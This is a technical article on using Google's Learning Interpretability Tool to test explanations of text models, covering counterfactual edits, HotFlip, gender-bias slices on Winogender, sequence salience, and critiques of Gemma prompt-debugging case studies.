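The simplest way to test an explanation is to edit the input by hand in LIT's Datapoint Editor. This suits a user with a specific suspicion, who can change one word and keep the sentence grammatical.

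LIT has generators for changing many texts at once. The word replacer takes rules such as "great -> terrible" and applies them to every selected text that contains the word, or to the whole dataset if the user hasn't selected anything. According to LIT's *UI Guide*, a rule can also list alternatives, so "great -> terrible | bad" makes two copies of each text.

The scrambler puts the words in random order. If a classifier is nearly as accurate on scrambled reviews, it probably relies on which words appear and makes little use of their order. A large drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because the classifier has probably never seen scrambled text.

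Back-translation paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. The correct label should stay the same, so a different prediction suggests that the model is sensitive to wording. It could also mean that the translation changed the meaning by dropping a word like "hardly" or "sometimes", so the user has to read the paraphrase to check.

Many edits also change the correct label. If the word replacer turns "this movie is good" into "this movie is terrible", the copy keeps the label "positive". The user has to change it to "negative" before adding the copy to the dataset, or the metrics table will count a correct prediction as a mistake.

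### HotFlip and Ablation Flip

HotFlip and Ablation Flip search for an edit that changes the prediction, so the user doesn't need to suspect a particular word.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed HotFlip to fool classifiers that read text one character at a time. In a news story about Soweto, they changed "mood" to "mooP", and the classifier's prediction changed from "World", with 57 per cent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 per cent confidence.

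HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate which swap would do the most damage. Let *J* be the model's *loss*, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label, and let **g**ᵢ be the gradient of *J* for the token at position *i*. If token *b* replaces token *a* at that position, the loss changes by approximately

Δ*J* ≈ **g**ᵢ · (**e**_b − **e**_a)

HotFlip chooses the position and the new token that make this value largest. It needs the embedding table because **e**_b could be the embedding of any token in the model's vocabulary.

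Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 0.5) and its gradient is (−0.4, 0.2). There are three candidates to replace it:

| New token | Embedding | Difference from "good" | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| film | (0, −0.5) | (−1, −1) | 0.2 |
| dull | (−1, 0.5) | (−2, 0) | 0.8 |

HotFlip would choose "dull". A 12-token sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow about 360,000 swaps, and trying each one would take a separate run of the model. HotFlip is faster because it can rank them after one forward and one backward pass. To make several swaps, it applies one, recalculates the gradients and looks for the next.

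The estimate has the same weakness as Grad·Input, since it assumes that the slope is constant between the two embeddings. If **e**_b were all zeros, the formula would give the negative of Grad·Input for the loss. The weakness does less harm here because the user can see from the model's prediction for the new text whether a swap worked, though a bad estimate may still make HotFlip miss a better one.

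A more serious problem is that swapping whole words tends to change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that if "good" becomes "bad" in "this was a good movie", the model should change its prediction. So when they adapted HotFlip to a word-level classifier of film reviews, they required the two words to be the same part of speech and to have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also didn't replace very common words like "the". In the table above, the similarity rule would leave only "fine", with an estimated rise of 0.1.

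With these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues could make the classifier mislabel only 41 reviews, 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly. Some of the 41 reveal a real fault. One negative review said that "enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film. Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier mislabel the review, although the praise was only for the name.

LIT's version looks for as few substitutions as possible, which doesn't necessarily preserve the meaning. According to the Learning Interpretability Tool guide, it replaces the most influential token with the one that has the most opposite influence. This will often mean replacing a word like "good" with "bad", so a changed prediction may only show that the classifier responds to sentiment words, as it should.

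Ablation Flip drops tokens until the prediction changes. It doesn't use gradients, so it has to run the model on each shortened text it tries. A 12-token sentence has 12 versions with one token missing, 66 with two and 220 with three. Many of these will be ungrammatical.

### Keeping the edit next to the original

LIT keeps the original text, saves each edit as a new example, and records which example it came from. In the data table, the new example appears directly below its source.

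If the user clicks "Add and Compare", LIT pins the original as a reference and shows its predictions and salience maps side by side with those of the edited copy. When one original has several edited copies, the user can step through the pairs. The user can also select the "parents" or "children" of the current examples from a menu, which helps after a generator has added hundreds of copies.

PAIR's tutorial on salience maps compares four versions of one phrase. Starting from "a sometimes tedious film", PAIR changed only "sometimes" to "often", then only "tedious" to "exciting", and then both words. The classifier labeled both "tedious" versions negative and both "exciting" versions positive. It was slightly more confident about "often exciting" than "sometimes exciting". Testing each change separately showed that "exciting" reversed the prediction and "often" made only a small difference.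 PAIR couldn't have separated these effects by testing only the version with both changes.

### Negation in film reviews

In the first of three case studies published in 2020, Tenney and colleagues tested whether a BERT classifier could handle negation. It classified all 56 reviews containing "not" correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A classifier that got 5 per cent of such reviews wrong would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of a perfect score (0.95⁵⁶ ≈ 0.057). Searching for "not" also misses "never", "hardly" and contractions such as "isn't".

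Tenney and colleagues therefore edited the gangster-film review, changing "not" and "ultimate" in turn:

| Sentence | Prediction |
|---|---|
| It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | negative |
| It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | strongly positive |
| It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie. | mildly positive |

The third sentence is the most informative. It differs from the first only in using "worst" instead of "ultimate", so if the classifier just added up a score for each word, "worst" would have to score as more positive than "ultimate". That is hard to believe of a model trained on film reviews. The classifier is much more likely to be combining "not" with the words that follow.

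Testing a fourth sentence, "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie", would have strengthened the argument by confirming that the classifier treats "worst" as negative when "not" is absent, but Tenney and colleagues didn't report this test. The classifier might have learned "not the worst" as a stock phrase, since reviewers use it often. So the edits are good evidence that the classifier handled negation in this sentence, but they are little evidence of how it handles sentences where "not" is further from the word it negates.

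### Pronouns and occupations

In the second case study, Tenney and colleagues checked whether a *coreference* model associated occupations with gender. A coreference model works out which person or thing a word like "she" refers to. They used Winogender, a dataset of matched sentences, so they didn't need to make their own edits.

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built Winogender from 120 templates, two for each of 60 occupations. Each template mentions someone by occupation, a second person and a pronoun, as in "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash." The pronoun refers to the customer, and it still does if "he" becomes "she". In the other template for the same occupation, the pronoun refers to the technician. With three pronouns and two ways of naming the second person, the templates produce 720 sentences.

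The LIT demonstration adds official US figures for the share of women in each occupation. Tenney and colleagues used a plot of these figures to select occupations where women make up less than 25 per cent of workers. They then split the results in the metrics table by pronoun and by correct answer to get *sliced metrics*, which are scores for separate parts of the data. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83 per cent of the time and female pronouns 37.5 per cent of the time.

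Sliced metrics usually can't show what causes a gap between groups. If a classifier does worse on reviews that mention women, those reviews may also be longer or about different films. Winogender uses the same templates with each pronoun, so the pronoun itself must account for the gap of 45.5 percentage points, which makes this the strongest result of the three case studies.

The size of the gap is less certain. LIT's walkthrough, *Gender Bias in Coreference*, gives 91 per cent for male pronouns and 37 per cent for female ones on what seems to be the same slice, and doesn't explain why these figures differ from the paper's. The slice is also small, since the full dataset has only 120 sentences per pronoun in which the worker is the right answer, and these come in pairs that differ only in how they name the second person.

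The two percentages also don't show whether the model has learned stereotypes about particular occupations. A model that preferred to link "he" to any worker would show the same gap on male-dominated occupations. To separate the two explanations, a user would also need to look at female-dominated occupations. The model is following stereotypes if the gap reverses there, and favours men regardless of occupation if the gap stays the same.

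Rudinger and colleagues found signs of both in the three older systems they tested. All three linked male pronouns to the worker more often than female ones. The neural system did so for 87 per cent of male pronouns and 80 per cent of female ones, and the rule-based system for 72 per cent and 29 per cent. Each system's preference also correlated with the share of women in the occupation, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.55.

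In the walkthrough's single example, the model links "he" to the technician. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial suggests that social bias may be the reason because only 40 per cent of technicians are women. That is close to an even split, so technicians are a weak example of a male stereotype, and the slice is much better evidence than this example.

### A wrong phrase in a summary

In the third case study, Tenney and colleagues looked for the origin of a mistake in one of T5's summaries, which said that Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". They found this summary by plotting each summary's ROUGE score, which measures how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary, and picking one with a middling score.

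Tenney and colleagues then retrieved 25 training examples with LIT's similarity searcher, which uses embeddings to find a text's *nearest neighbours* in an index prepared beforehand. The search is approximate, which makes it fast enough to use interactively. They blamed the training data because "captain" and "former" appeared so often in these neighbours.

LIT puts the similarity searcher in the same tab as the word replacer and HotFlip, but the searcher retrieves existing texts instead of editing the input. A retrieved article differs from the original in hundreds of uncontrolled ways, so the result is only a correlation. It is also a weak one, because a search for texts similar to a story about a cricket captain would probably return many containing the word "captain", whether or not those texts had caused the mistake.

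If the news article contained "former captain", a user could delete the phrase and see whether T5 still wrote it. If T5 no longer did, it had probably taken the phrase from the article. But editing the article can't show what T5 learned from a particular training example, and the user would have to retrain the model to find that out.

### Why one pair can't clear a model of bias

PAIR tested a film-review classifier for sexism by editing a single text. Changing "actress" and "her" to "actor" and "his" barely affected the result, and PAIR concluded that "at least for this particular example" the model wasn't being sexist.

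That caveat matters because even a biased model treats many pairs alike. The neural system that Rudinger and colleagues tested resolved the male and female versions differently in 13 per cent of pairs. Someone who tried one pair at random would have had an 87 per cent chance of seeing no difference. With ten pairs, that chance would still be about 25 per cent if the pairs were independent. Rudinger and colleagues warn that even their full dataset can't prove that a system is free of bias, although it can demonstrate bias.

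The review was also a poor test for bias because it contained strongly negative words such as "hampered", which the maps ranked well above "actress". Suppose the classifier turns a total score into a probability with the usual S-shaped function, and that changing "actress" to "actor" lowers the score for "negative" by 0.5. A review with a 99 per cent probability of being negative would drop only to 98.4 per cent, while a borderline review at 55 per cent would drop to 43 per cent and become positive. A biased model could therefore keep its prediction on a strongly negative review, although PAIR expected a sexist model to reverse it.

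PAIR also changed two words at once. If "actor" made the review slightly more negative and "his" made it slightly less so, the two effects would cancel. Changing one word at a time, as in the "tedious" example, would have ruled this out, although it would also have produced a perhaps odd sentence, "the actor gave her best performance".

A better test would make the same change in every review that mentions an actress and record the difference in prediction for each pair. LIT's word replacer can do this, and Wexler and Tenney recommend using altered examples to find out whether a failure generalises. The average difference shows whether the change shifts predictions in one direction overall. It also helps to check the share of pairs with different predictions, since large effects in opposite directions could average out to zero. PAIR's relative TCAV test used many reviews with "actor" and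 "actress", but it tested a direction in the model's embeddings and didn't compare the predictions pair by pair.

### Edits that change more than intended

A simple replacement rule can produce errors when a user applies it to a whole dataset. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her performance" but to "him" in "the director let her down". If the word replacer always replaces "her" with "his", some reviews will become ungrammatical, and the bad grammar may affect the classifier's prediction. The user can write "her -> his | him" to get both versions, but then has to delete the wrong one each time.

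*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) explains that a user can attribute a different prediction to the changed words if the edited text is fluent and similar to what the model normally sees. Otherwise, the model may be reacting to strange input. Researchers raise the same objection to masking words when they test salience methods, and it also applies to the scrambler and Ablation Flip. If Ablation Flip reverses a prediction by dropping "not" but leaves a gap in the sentence, the user can rewrite the sentence naturally without "not" and run it again.

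Automatic checks on the new text help only a little. One of the 41 successful edits by Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "culkin exudes none of the charm" to "culkin infuses none of the charm". The swap passed the checks because both words are verbs with similar embeddings, but few people would write the second version.

A fluent edit can also change two things at once. Winogender includes "they" as a gender-neutral pronoun, and the older systems often linked it to neither person in the sentence. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that the systems may have read "they" as plural. If so, replacing "she" with "they" changes number as well as gender, and you can't tell which change caused a different answer. Replacing "she" with "he" changes only gender.

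People can catch some of these faults by reading the edited texts. Rudinger and colleagues had ten crowd workers judge each of their 720 sentences, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on all but two, which used the pronoun "they". Few LIT users could collect 7,200 judgments, but they could read a random sample of the edited texts before trusting a result from the whole dataset.

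## How does sequence salience explain text that a model writes?

A generative model doesn't produce a single label to explain, so the user selects part of the output, called the *target span*, and LIT scores the tokens that come before it. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues describe this method in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*.

Prompts can also be much longer than a film review, with hundreds or thousands of tokens. Some older tools for translation models drew a grid with a row for each input token and a column for each output token. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token reply, that grid would have 100,000 cells. LIT instead colours the text to show the scores for one target span at a time.

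### From a prompt to a set of scores

The calculation has seven steps:

1. LIT sends the prompt to the model's `generate()` function, which returns one or more replies.
2. The `tokenize()` function splits the text into tokens.
3. The user selects a target span in the reply.
4. The `salience()` function runs the model again on the prompt and the finished reply together.
5. At each position, it calculates a loss for the token that actually comes next, ℓₜ = −log *p*(*y*ₜ | all earlier tokens). The loss is small if the model gave that token a high probability.
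6. It multiplies each loss by a mask *m*ₜ, which is 1 for tokens in the target span and 0 for all others. The total is *L* = Σₜ *m*ₜℓₜ.
7. It calculates the gradient of *L* for each token's embedding, **g**ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂**e**ᵢ, and turns this into one score with Grad L2 Norm (the gradient's length) or Grad·Input (its product with the embedding).

Step 4 uses *teacher forcing*, which means giving the model a fixed text and recording its predictions without letting it choose any tokens. This is needed because choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient. It also saves time, because a single pass over a finished 40-token reply gives all 40 losses, while writing that reply took 40 predictions, one after another.

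Teacher forcing also limits what the scores can measure. Suppose a prompt asks for an analysis followed by a recommendation, and the user selects the recommendation. The analysis is treated as fixed text, so the gradients don't include the prompt's influence on its wording. An instruction that affected the recommendation only by changing the analysis could therefore get a low score. The analysis would probably get a high score instead, and the user could then select it to get a second salience map.

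This can also make a salience map seem inconsistent with the result of an edit. When the user changes the prompt, LIT generates a new reply, so the analysis may change too. Deleting an instruction with a low score could therefore reverse the recommendation even if LIT had calculated the score correctly. To test only the instruction's direct influence, the user could paste the original analysis into the prompt and have the model write just the recommendation.

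### Matching each prediction to its token

The model's output at one position is a prediction for the next, so the targets have to move by one place. Keras' *GemmaCausalLM model*, the documentation for running Gemma in the Keras software library, uses the text "Keras is deep learning library" as an example. Suppose the prompt was "Keras is", the model wrote the rest, and the user wants to explain "learning library":

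| Token the model has just read | Token to predict | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| start marker | Keras | 0 |
| Keras | is | 0 |
| is | deep | 0 |
| deep | learning | 1 |
| learning | library | 1 |
| library | end marker | 0 |

The word "library" has a gradient of zero because neither of the selected predictions depends on it. "Learning" has a nonzero gradient even though it is in the target span, because it helps to predict "library".

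If the mask were one row too low, the scores would explain "library" and the end marker instead, and the map would probably look just as plausible. SourceForge's copy of the LIT 1.3 notes lists a fix for an unspecified "indexing issue" in the sequence salience module, which is a good reason to upgrade from version 1.1 or 1.2.

Keras also has a worked example of the gradient calculation, but the example has no mask, so its gradients cover the predictions for the whole text, including the prompt. A developer who wants to explain one sentence has to add the mask.

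### How the code reaches the embeddings

`generate()` returns only the output, but calculating salience requires the embeddings that the model used. Gemma's Keras version therefore has a second function, `score()`, which accepts a *layer hook*. The hook is a function, written by the developer, that receives the model's internal numbers at each stage and must return numbers of the same shape for the next stage to use.

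In KerasNLP's code for Llama, the model looks up the embeddings and passes them to the hook with the index −1. It then runs the transformer layers in order and passes each layer's output to the hook with that layer's index, starting at 0. Finally, it calculates a separate loss for each token.

For sequence salience, the hook acts only on the embeddings. It saves a reference to them, sets TensorFlow to track their gradients and returns them unchanged. The salience code then masks the losses and uses TensorFlow to calculate the gradient of their sum.

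The simplified code in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* gives the embeddings the index 0, but in the Keras version that index refers to the output of the first transformer layer. A developer who used the paper's hook with Gemma would get gradients for the wrong layer, with no error message because the array would have the right shape. Attention has already mixed information from different tokens by that point, so the scores would no longer belong to single tokens.

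The hook can also change the numbers before returning them, which would let a developer feed in altered embeddings, as Integrated Gradients requires. When Mullins (2024) copied the hook from Gemma to Mistral, he mentioned two uses besides salience maps. One was *patching*, in which researchers typically replace some of a model's internal numbers with those from another run to see what changes. The other was *training data attribution*, which looks for the training examples that influenced an output.

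### Why LIT offers only two methods here

Tenney, Mullins and colleagues included Grad L2 Norm and Grad·Input because each needs only one run of the model. If one run took two seconds, Integrated Gradients with 100 steps would take more than three minutes for every sentence the user clicked on, and LIME could take even longer. Developers can add either of these slower methods through a similar interface, but neither would suit someone who wants to change a prompt and see the result immediately.

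Grad L2 Norm is also supported by good results from Bastings and colleagues and from Madsen and colleagues, but both groups tested classifiers. Grad·Input has weaker support because it did badly on BERT. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues concede that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior", and present the scores as useful hints about what is likely to matter.

A developer who writes a new wrapper for Grad·Input also has to reverse the sign of its scores if a positive score is to mean support, as it does in a classifier. PAIR reads classifier scores that way because they use the gradient of the prediction's score. Sequence salience uses the gradient of the loss, which falls as the target becomes more likely. The paper prints code only for Grad L2 Norm, which isn't affected by the gradient's sign.

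### Adding up scores over words, sentences and paragraphs

LIT can colour a prompt by *segments* (words, sentences, lines or paragraphs) instead of tokens. The module uses words by default. Users can also define their own segments with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. For instance, they could make each worked example in a prompt one segment.

According to Learning Interpretability Tool's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a segment's score is the sum of its tokens' scores:

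score(*S*) = Σ score(*i*), for every token *i* in *S*

This favours long segments, especially with Grad L2 Norm, because its scores can't be negative and each extra token can only raise the total. Compare a long paragraph with a short clause:

| Segment | Tokens | Score per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Clause | 4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Each token in the clause has eight times the score of a token in the paragraph, but LIT would colour the paragraph more darkly. The darker colour may be justified, because removing 40 tokens is a bigger change than removing four and may well affect the output more. But a developer looking for the phrase to fix would do better to start with the clause.

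LIT could use averages instead, but these would favor short segments. A single comma with a score of 0.09 would outrank the clause, and one important word in a long sentence would hardly raise the sentence's average.

Google's codelab advises users to start with the largest sensible segments and then look at smaller ones. This is convenient with a long prompt, but the bias towards length could lead them to examine the wrong segment. Suppose the clause belongs to a 14-token paragraph whose other ten tokens score 0.005 each. The paragraph totals 0.37, still less than 0.40, so a user who examined only the top-scoring paragraph would miss the clause. Checking the word-level map before ruling out a paragraph would avoid this.

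With Grad·Input, positive and negative scores can cancel when they are added across a sentence. If one token scores +0.30, another scores −0.28, and the rest score zero, the sentence's total is 0.02. It would look much less important than a sentence with a single token at +0.05. The total still estimates the effect of shrinking all the sentence's embeddings to zero together. But a pale sentence could contain nothing important or two strong influences in opposite directions, and the user has to switch to token-level scores to find out which.

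### The effect of long segments on the eye

LIT displays the prompt as running text, with the colour behind the words. Many older tools put each token in its own box, which breaks up the lines and makes a long prompt hard to scan. LIT users can still choose the boxes, and they can also make the text denser or adjust the strength of the colours.

Tenney, Mullins and colleagues acknowledge that running text may bias where people look, because a long segment covers more of the screen and so looks more important than its score implies. They add that summing scores over many tokens may have a similar effect. In the cases they tried, this didn't seem to be a major problem. Short segments such as punctuation and common words didn't get high scores, and the important segments were still easy to spot.

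This reply isn't very convincing. A bias towards length would also produce low scores for short segments, so those scores can't be evidence against it. The team also had to know which segments were important to say that they were easy to spot, and they call their own evaluation "anecdotal". A better check would be to compare the ranking of segments with their lengths over many prompts, or to delete a long segment and a short one with similar scores and see which deletion affects the output more.

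### When the target span has several tokens

Selecting a sentence in the reply makes every token in it a target. Users can also hold down the shift key to select several segments together. In either case, LIT adds up the losses before it calculates the gradient, so the gradient for token *i* is

**g**ᵢ = Σₜ *m*ₜ **g**ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾

where **g**ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the gradient for target token *t* alone. These gradients can cancel. Suppose a word in the prompt has the gradient (0.3, −0.4) for one target token and (−0.3, 0.4) for another. Each has a length of 0.5, so the word would get a Grad L2 Norm score of 0.5 if the user selected either target alone. If the user selects both, the sum is (0, 0) and the score is 0.

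Grad L2 Norm can therefore hide a word's influence even though its scores are never negative. This could happen if a small change to the word's embedding made one target token more likely and the other less likely by the same amount. LIT could avoid this by calculating the gradient's length for each target token and adding the lengths, but the simplest way would take 20 gradient calculations for a 20-token sentence. For now, a user who doubts a map can select the sentence's main words one at a time.

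Before any rescaling, the Grad·Input map for a sentence is exactly the sum of the maps for its tokens. Grad L2 Norm maps usually don't add up this way, so a word can be dark when the user selects one word of the reply and pale when the user selects the whole sentence.

The target tokens also don't count equally. Before calculating probabilities, the model gives every possible token a raw score, or *logit*. If the model gives a target token a probability of *p*, the slope of that token's loss with respect to its logit is *p* − 1. The slope is −0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and −0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. If a prompt word affects both tokens' logits equally, it affects the first token's loss 50 times as much as the second's.

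The salience map for a sentence may therefore mostly explain the few tokens the model was least sure of. This is often useful, because predictable tokens, such as "York" after "New", rarely need explaining. But the uncertain token may be a trivial choice between "a" and "the", while the word the developer cares about was nearly certain. Selecting only that word would keep the other tokens in the sentence from affecting the map.

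### Explaining text the model didn't write

Teacher forcing works with any text, so users can choose a target other than the model's own reply. They can enter one or load a dataset whose "target" field holds, for example, the correct answers to a set of maths problems. The module then lists the dataset's text and the model's replies separately, and users choose which to explain.

Tenney, Mullins and colleagues describe this as changing the question from "why did it predict this" to "what would make it predict this". If a model recommends a dish it should have advised against, the developer can enter "Avoid" as the target and look for the parts of the prompt that affect the probability of that word. The team suggests that the developer can use this to find instructions to strengthen, or parts of the prompt that might cause problems.

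Grad L2 Norm can't distinguish these two because its scores have no sign. Grad·Input's signs could separate them, but given its poor record on BERT, changing each part of the prompt and rerunning the model would be safer.

The team calls the alternative target "contrastive", but LIT draws an ordinary salience map for one text at a time. A heading that prompts the model to write a recommendation could be dark in the maps for both "Avoid" and "You have to try it" without explaining the choice between them. A direct comparison would take the gradient of the difference between the two losses, so influences shared by both would cancel. The team lists this kind of contrastive explanation as future work.

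The later tokens in a longer alternative may also reveal little about the choice. If the target is "Not suitable for you", the model's input already includes "Not suitable" when it predicts "for". The decision against the dish is mostly in the first word or two, so those are the best to select.

### Comparing two maps

LIT's side-by-side view also works for sequence salience, with the pinned example on the left and the selected or edited one on the right. Users can use it to compare the original prompt with a new version, or the correct answer with the model's reply to the same prompt. They have to choose the same type of segment on both sides and select the corresponding span in each.

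The user can also load two models and give both the same prompt, as the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial does with the 2B and 7B versions of Gemma. It is better to compare which segments stand out than how dark they are, because a gradient's length depends on the scale of a model's embeddings, and a score of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in both models.

### Supported models and memory

LIT's ready-made wrappers for Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2 use either KerasNLP or Hugging Face's Transformers library, and run on TensorFlow or PyTorch. Google's setup code loads all the models in a session with the same library and runtime, so a user can't compare a KerasNLP model with a Transformers one in that setup. For other models, a developer can add a hook or calculate the gradients with existing software, such as Captum or Inseq, a toolkit for explaining generated text.

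LIT lists the functions that generate, tokenize and score text as separate models, but according to Google's codelab they all share one loaded copy of Gemma, so the weights take up memory only once. LIT also sends its requests in the background, which keeps the page usable while the model is running.

The T4 graphics processor in Colab's free tier is enough for Gemma 2B. For Gemma 7B, Google says users need paid access to a V100, L4 or A100. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial recommends a processor with 40 GB of memory, such as the A100, for loading both models to compare them.

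The models' weights take up much of that memory. Keras lists 2.51 billion parameters for the 2B model and 8.54 billion for the 7B model. Google's setup stores each parameter in half precision, which takes two bytes, so the two models' weights alone need about 22 GB. At full precision they would need about 44 GB and wouldn't fit. The gradient calculation also has to keep intermediate results from every layer, which take up more memory as the text gets longer. A developer with a prompt of several thousand tokens would have to raise the codelab's 512-token limit and might then run out of memory on a processor that handled the tutorial's examples.

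## What did prompt debugging with Gemma show?

The LIT team has published three cases of debugging Gemma prompts with sequence salience. In one, a developer found and corrected a mistake in the prompt, and Gemma's answer improved. In another, moving two instructions changed the salience map sharply but hardly affected the answer. In the third, an edit made the map clearer, but the answer stayed wrong.

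### A wrong example in a restaurant prompt

In the first case, an imaginary developer is building a feature that recommends dishes. The developer writes a *few-shot prompt*, which contains worked examples of the task. Each example gives a person's tastes, a dish, a short analysis and a recommendation. All three describe someone with a sweet tooth who dislikes onions and garlic:

| Dish | Analysis | Recommendation |
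|---|---|---|
| Onion soup | it has cooked onions in it, which you don't like | You have to try it |
| Sourdough baguette | Home-made leaven bread in France is usually great | Likely good |
| Macaron | Sweet with many kinds of flavours | You have to try it |

The prompt ends with a new customer, who likes cheese and can't eat eggs, and a new dish, quiche Lorraine. Gemma's 2B model correctly wrote that the quiche contained cheese and eggs, but then added, "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

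To find out why, the developer selects this recommendation and colours the prompt by sentence. In the LIT tutorial's map, the opening instruction to analyse a menu item has the highest score. The analysis lines of the three examples come next, and the one for onion soup scores highest of the three. Reading on from there, the developer sees that the next line recommends onion soup to someone who dislikes onions, probably because of a copy-and-paste error. After the developer changes that recommendation to "Avoid", Gemma advises the customer to avoid the quiche. The new map looks "largely the same" as the first.

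The map was useful because it led the developer to the right example. But the high score was on the analysis, which was correct, and the developer found the mistake by reading the line below it. The map also hardly changed after the correction, so it couldn't show whether the prompt contained a mistake. Someone who started with the corrected prompt would also have checked the onion soup example and found nothing wrong.

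Length may account for part of the onion soup analysis's score, since LIT sums token scores. The analysis is the longest line in the three examples, with 11 words including its label, while the other two analyses have nine and seven. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the opening instruction scored higher with only seven words.

The developer could also have found the mistake quickly by checking three recommendations against the stated tastes. The tutorial says sequence salience can speed up such a search, but it reports no times. Another option is to delete each example in turn and rerun the model, which takes three runs and also works with a model like Gemini. A salience map would probably save more effort in a prompt with 50 examples.

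It is also unclear why the correction worked. As the table shows, all three examples originally ended with a positive recommendation. Changing one to "Avoid" removed a contradiction, but it also gave Gemma its first example of a negative answer. The developer could test which change mattered by leaving the onion soup example wrong and adding a fourth example with a correct "Avoid". If Gemma then advised against the quiche, the lack of a negative example was probably the main problem.

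Gemma's corrected answer still contained a mistake. In Google's codelab, the new analysis reads, "This dish contains eggs and cheese, which you don't like." Google points out that the customer can't eat eggs, which is different from disliking them, but doesn't mention that the customer likes cheese. The onion soup analysis also contains the words "which you don't like", so Gemma may have copied them from there. A salience map for that phrase could have tested this, but the published maps cover only the recommendation.

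### Adding two principles, then moving them

Google next tried to improve the answer by adding two *constitutional principles*, or written rules for a good answer, between the prompt's opening instruction and its examples. The first was that the analysis should be brief. The second was that the analysis and recommendation should be clear about whether the dish suited someone with the stated dietary restriction. Gemma then wrote that the dish contained eggs, "which you can't eat", and its recommendation was "Not suitable for you."

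According to *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, the second principle and Gemma's analysis influenced this recommendation strongly and equally. In the codelab, Google says the map gives "additional confidence that the output is happening for the right reason."

The two answers are better evidence than the map. Gemma gave a wrong reason without the principles and the right one with them. Google added both principles at once, so this comparison can't show which one helped. The second scores higher on the map, but it is also the longest sentence in the prompt. It has 18 words, twice as many as the first, so length may again have raised the score. Removing each principle in turn would test them separately and take only two more runs.

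Google also used the map to explain the recommendation, although the mistake it wanted to fix was in the analysis. The recommendation, "Avoid", was already safe advice for someone who can't eat eggs.

The tutorial then moved the principles to their own section after the worked examples, which changed the salience map a lot. Before the move, the instruction and the second principle stood out. Afterwards, the influence was spread more evenly over the analysis lines and that principle. But Gemma's recommendation kept roughly the same meaning and only became shorter.

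The tutorial suggests that if the pattern held across many examples, Gemma might follow principles better when they come later in the prompt. The shorter answer fits the request for brevity, but the map doesn't support the suggestion, because the second principle seemed to stand out less after the move. A developer who chose the position by looking for the darkest principle would probably have left both at the top.

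### A wrong sum at a snack booth

The third case uses a problem from GSM8K, a public dataset of school maths problems. A snack booth makes $50 a day from popcorn and three times as much from cotton candy. The model has to calculate the booth's earnings over five days after paying $30 in rent and $75 for ingredients.

The prompt used the dataset's "Socratic" form, which breaks a problem into smaller questions. It gave the answers to the first four, including total takings of $1,000 and total costs of $105. Gemma only had to subtract the costs from the takings. It set up the subtraction correctly but got $995 instead of $895.

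The map for this result was diffuse, with similar scores for the numbers in the subtraction and all the earlier answers. The team then used LIT's side-by-side view to explain the correct answer from the dataset, and the map was very similar. They took this as a sign that the model "isn't quite sure what to pay attention to." But $995 and $895 differ by only one digit. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the two maps largely explain the same tokens, so they would probably look alike anyway.

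The team suspected that the dataset's calculation marks were confusing Gemma. The marks repeat each calculation in double angle brackets, for example 50*3=150, to signal when a model should use an external calculator. After the team deleted them, the map focused much more strongly on the numbers in the subtraction and the answers they came from, but Gemma still got the arithmetic wrong. The 7B model also failed with the edited prompt, and its map was similar to the 2B model's.

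The map may be sharper because the edited prompt has less repetition, rather than because Gemma's focus improved. In the original prompt, every result appears twice, once inside the marks and once straight after them. Deleting the marks leaves one copy, so scores that were divided between two copies may have moved to the remaining one.

In this case, the map led to a hypothesis that was wrong, or at least insufficient. The developer could have diagnosed the problem without the map, because Gemma's answer contained the right numbers but the wrong result. The LIT team eventually reached much the same diagnosis, concluding that Gemma, like many language models, is weak at arithmetic and may need a calculator.

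### When the map changes but the answer doesn't

The main edits had these effects:

| Edit | Salience map | Gemma's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the onion soup recommendation | Largely the same | From "worth trying" to "Avoid" |
| Move the two principles | Very different | Similar, but shorter |
| Delete the calculation marks | Much more focused | Still wrong |

Only one edit reversed Gemma's answer, and it left the map almost unchanged. The two edits that changed the map had little effect on the answer. LIT may still have calculated the scores correctly, because a model can be equally sensitive to the same line in two prompts while giving opposite answers. But to tell whether an edit has worked, developers have to read the new answer rather than check whether the map looks better.

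Tenney, Mullins and colleagues call the cases "illustrative examples", in keeping with their warning that salience scores are only hints. They had no control group, and they don't say how many other prompts they tried or how often the salience map misled them. They also didn't delete the highest-scoring sentences to see whether the answer changed. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar test on individual tokens, where masking about two of the top-scoring ones was enough to turn a model away from its error.

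### How to test whether the maps help

Researchers could give developers prompts with known faults and vary only the display. One group would use LIT's editor without a map, a second would use it with a map, and a third would use it with a fake map, in which the real scores are shuffled among the sentences. The fake map would test whether any colouring helps by making people read the prompt more carefully. A fourth group could have a button that deletes each sentence in turn and reruns the model, since this is the obvious alternative to a map.

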